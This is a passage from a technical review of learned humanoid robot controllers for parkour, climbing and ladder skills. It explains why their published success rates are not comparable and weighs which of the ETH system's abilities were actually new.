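The success rates reported for the ETH system (92.5%), GigaBrain (81.3%) and Light-Loco-Parkour (99.2%) can't be ranked against each other because they measure different things. The ETH figure is how often a robot with a perfect height map finds its way across eight obstacle courses. GigaBrain's is how often a robot with no map completes a movement chosen for it, and Light-Loco-Parkour's covers a single skill at one height.

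The choice of tests can change a result as much as the quality of the controller can. Light-Loco-Parkour averages 96% over climbs of 60, 65 and 70 cm. With the same network, adding the 75 cm climb lowers the average to 80%. An average over eight courses depends just as much on which eight the researchers choose.

Obstacles of nearly the same size can also be harder for one robot than for another. A 76 cm box is 58% of the G1's height, while a 75 cm box is 83% of Lightbot's. Dividing by height removes part of this difference but doesn't account for motor strength or arm reach. Chen and colleagues nevertheless compare their 99.2% for a climb with 95% for PHP and 96.2% for MGMT, and conclude that their controller does better. Gaps of three or four points are weak evidence for that conclusion because the robots, obstacles and rules all differ.

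Results on hardware can be higher than in simulation. Ongan and colleagues report 93% on hardware and between 70% and 90% in simulation. But the simulated bars were up to 1.90 m high, while the real ones were no higher than 1.75 m, and each simulated height had only ten trials.

A fair comparison is feasible for at least one skill, ladder climbing. The ETH system and LadderMan both run on the G1, and Zhao and colleagues have promised to release their code. Thirty climbs with each controller on the same three ladders, from the same starting positions, would be more informative than all the percentages above. Because one system uses a LiDAR and the other a depth camera, the test would compare complete systems rather than controllers alone, but users would want that comparison.

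### Which abilities were new

Earlier systems had already demonstrated several of the ETH system's most striking abilities. LadderMan had shown a G1 climbing a ladder using onboard perception, and PHP had shown vaults and higher climbs. The use of a single network that selects skills based on what it perceives dates back at least to *Humanoid Parkour Learning* (Zhuang, Yao and Zhao, 2024), whose robot was trained without motion data and jumped onto 42 cm platforms and across 80 cm gaps. Light-Loco-Parkour combined stepping stones with climbing and vaulting two months before the ETH paper.

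Other general controllers could also get up after a fall. Cheng and colleagues list two earlier or contemporary trackers that, like their own system, handle both terrain and falls. All three follow a supplied movement, whereas the ETH robot gets up and continues toward its goal without one, so its recovery is more independent.

ACP is the only system compared here that handles ladders, stepping stones, vaults, box climbs, sitting down and getting up with one set of parameters. This matters because a robot that needs a different network for each obstacle also needs a reliable way to decide when to switch.

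Two further abilities stand out, but the evidence for them comes from simulation. The first is using the same box as a seat, a step or an obstacle to cross, depending on the goal's position and heading. PHP and Light-Loco-Parkour follow a commanded velocity, which cannot distinguish between stopping on top of a box and continuing past it the way a goal position can. The second is moving directly from one kind of support to another, such as from pallets onto a ladder. The real robot crosses several obstacles in sequence, but the published images do not establish that it can move between them without ordinary ground in between.

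ACP's strongest claim to novelty is its method. WoCoCo, SceneBot and OmniContact had already used contacts to command a learned controller, and AME-2 had used attention to read terrain. ACP connects the two by choosing contacts for nine body parts directly from the map, and it improves by learning from the contacts that worked.
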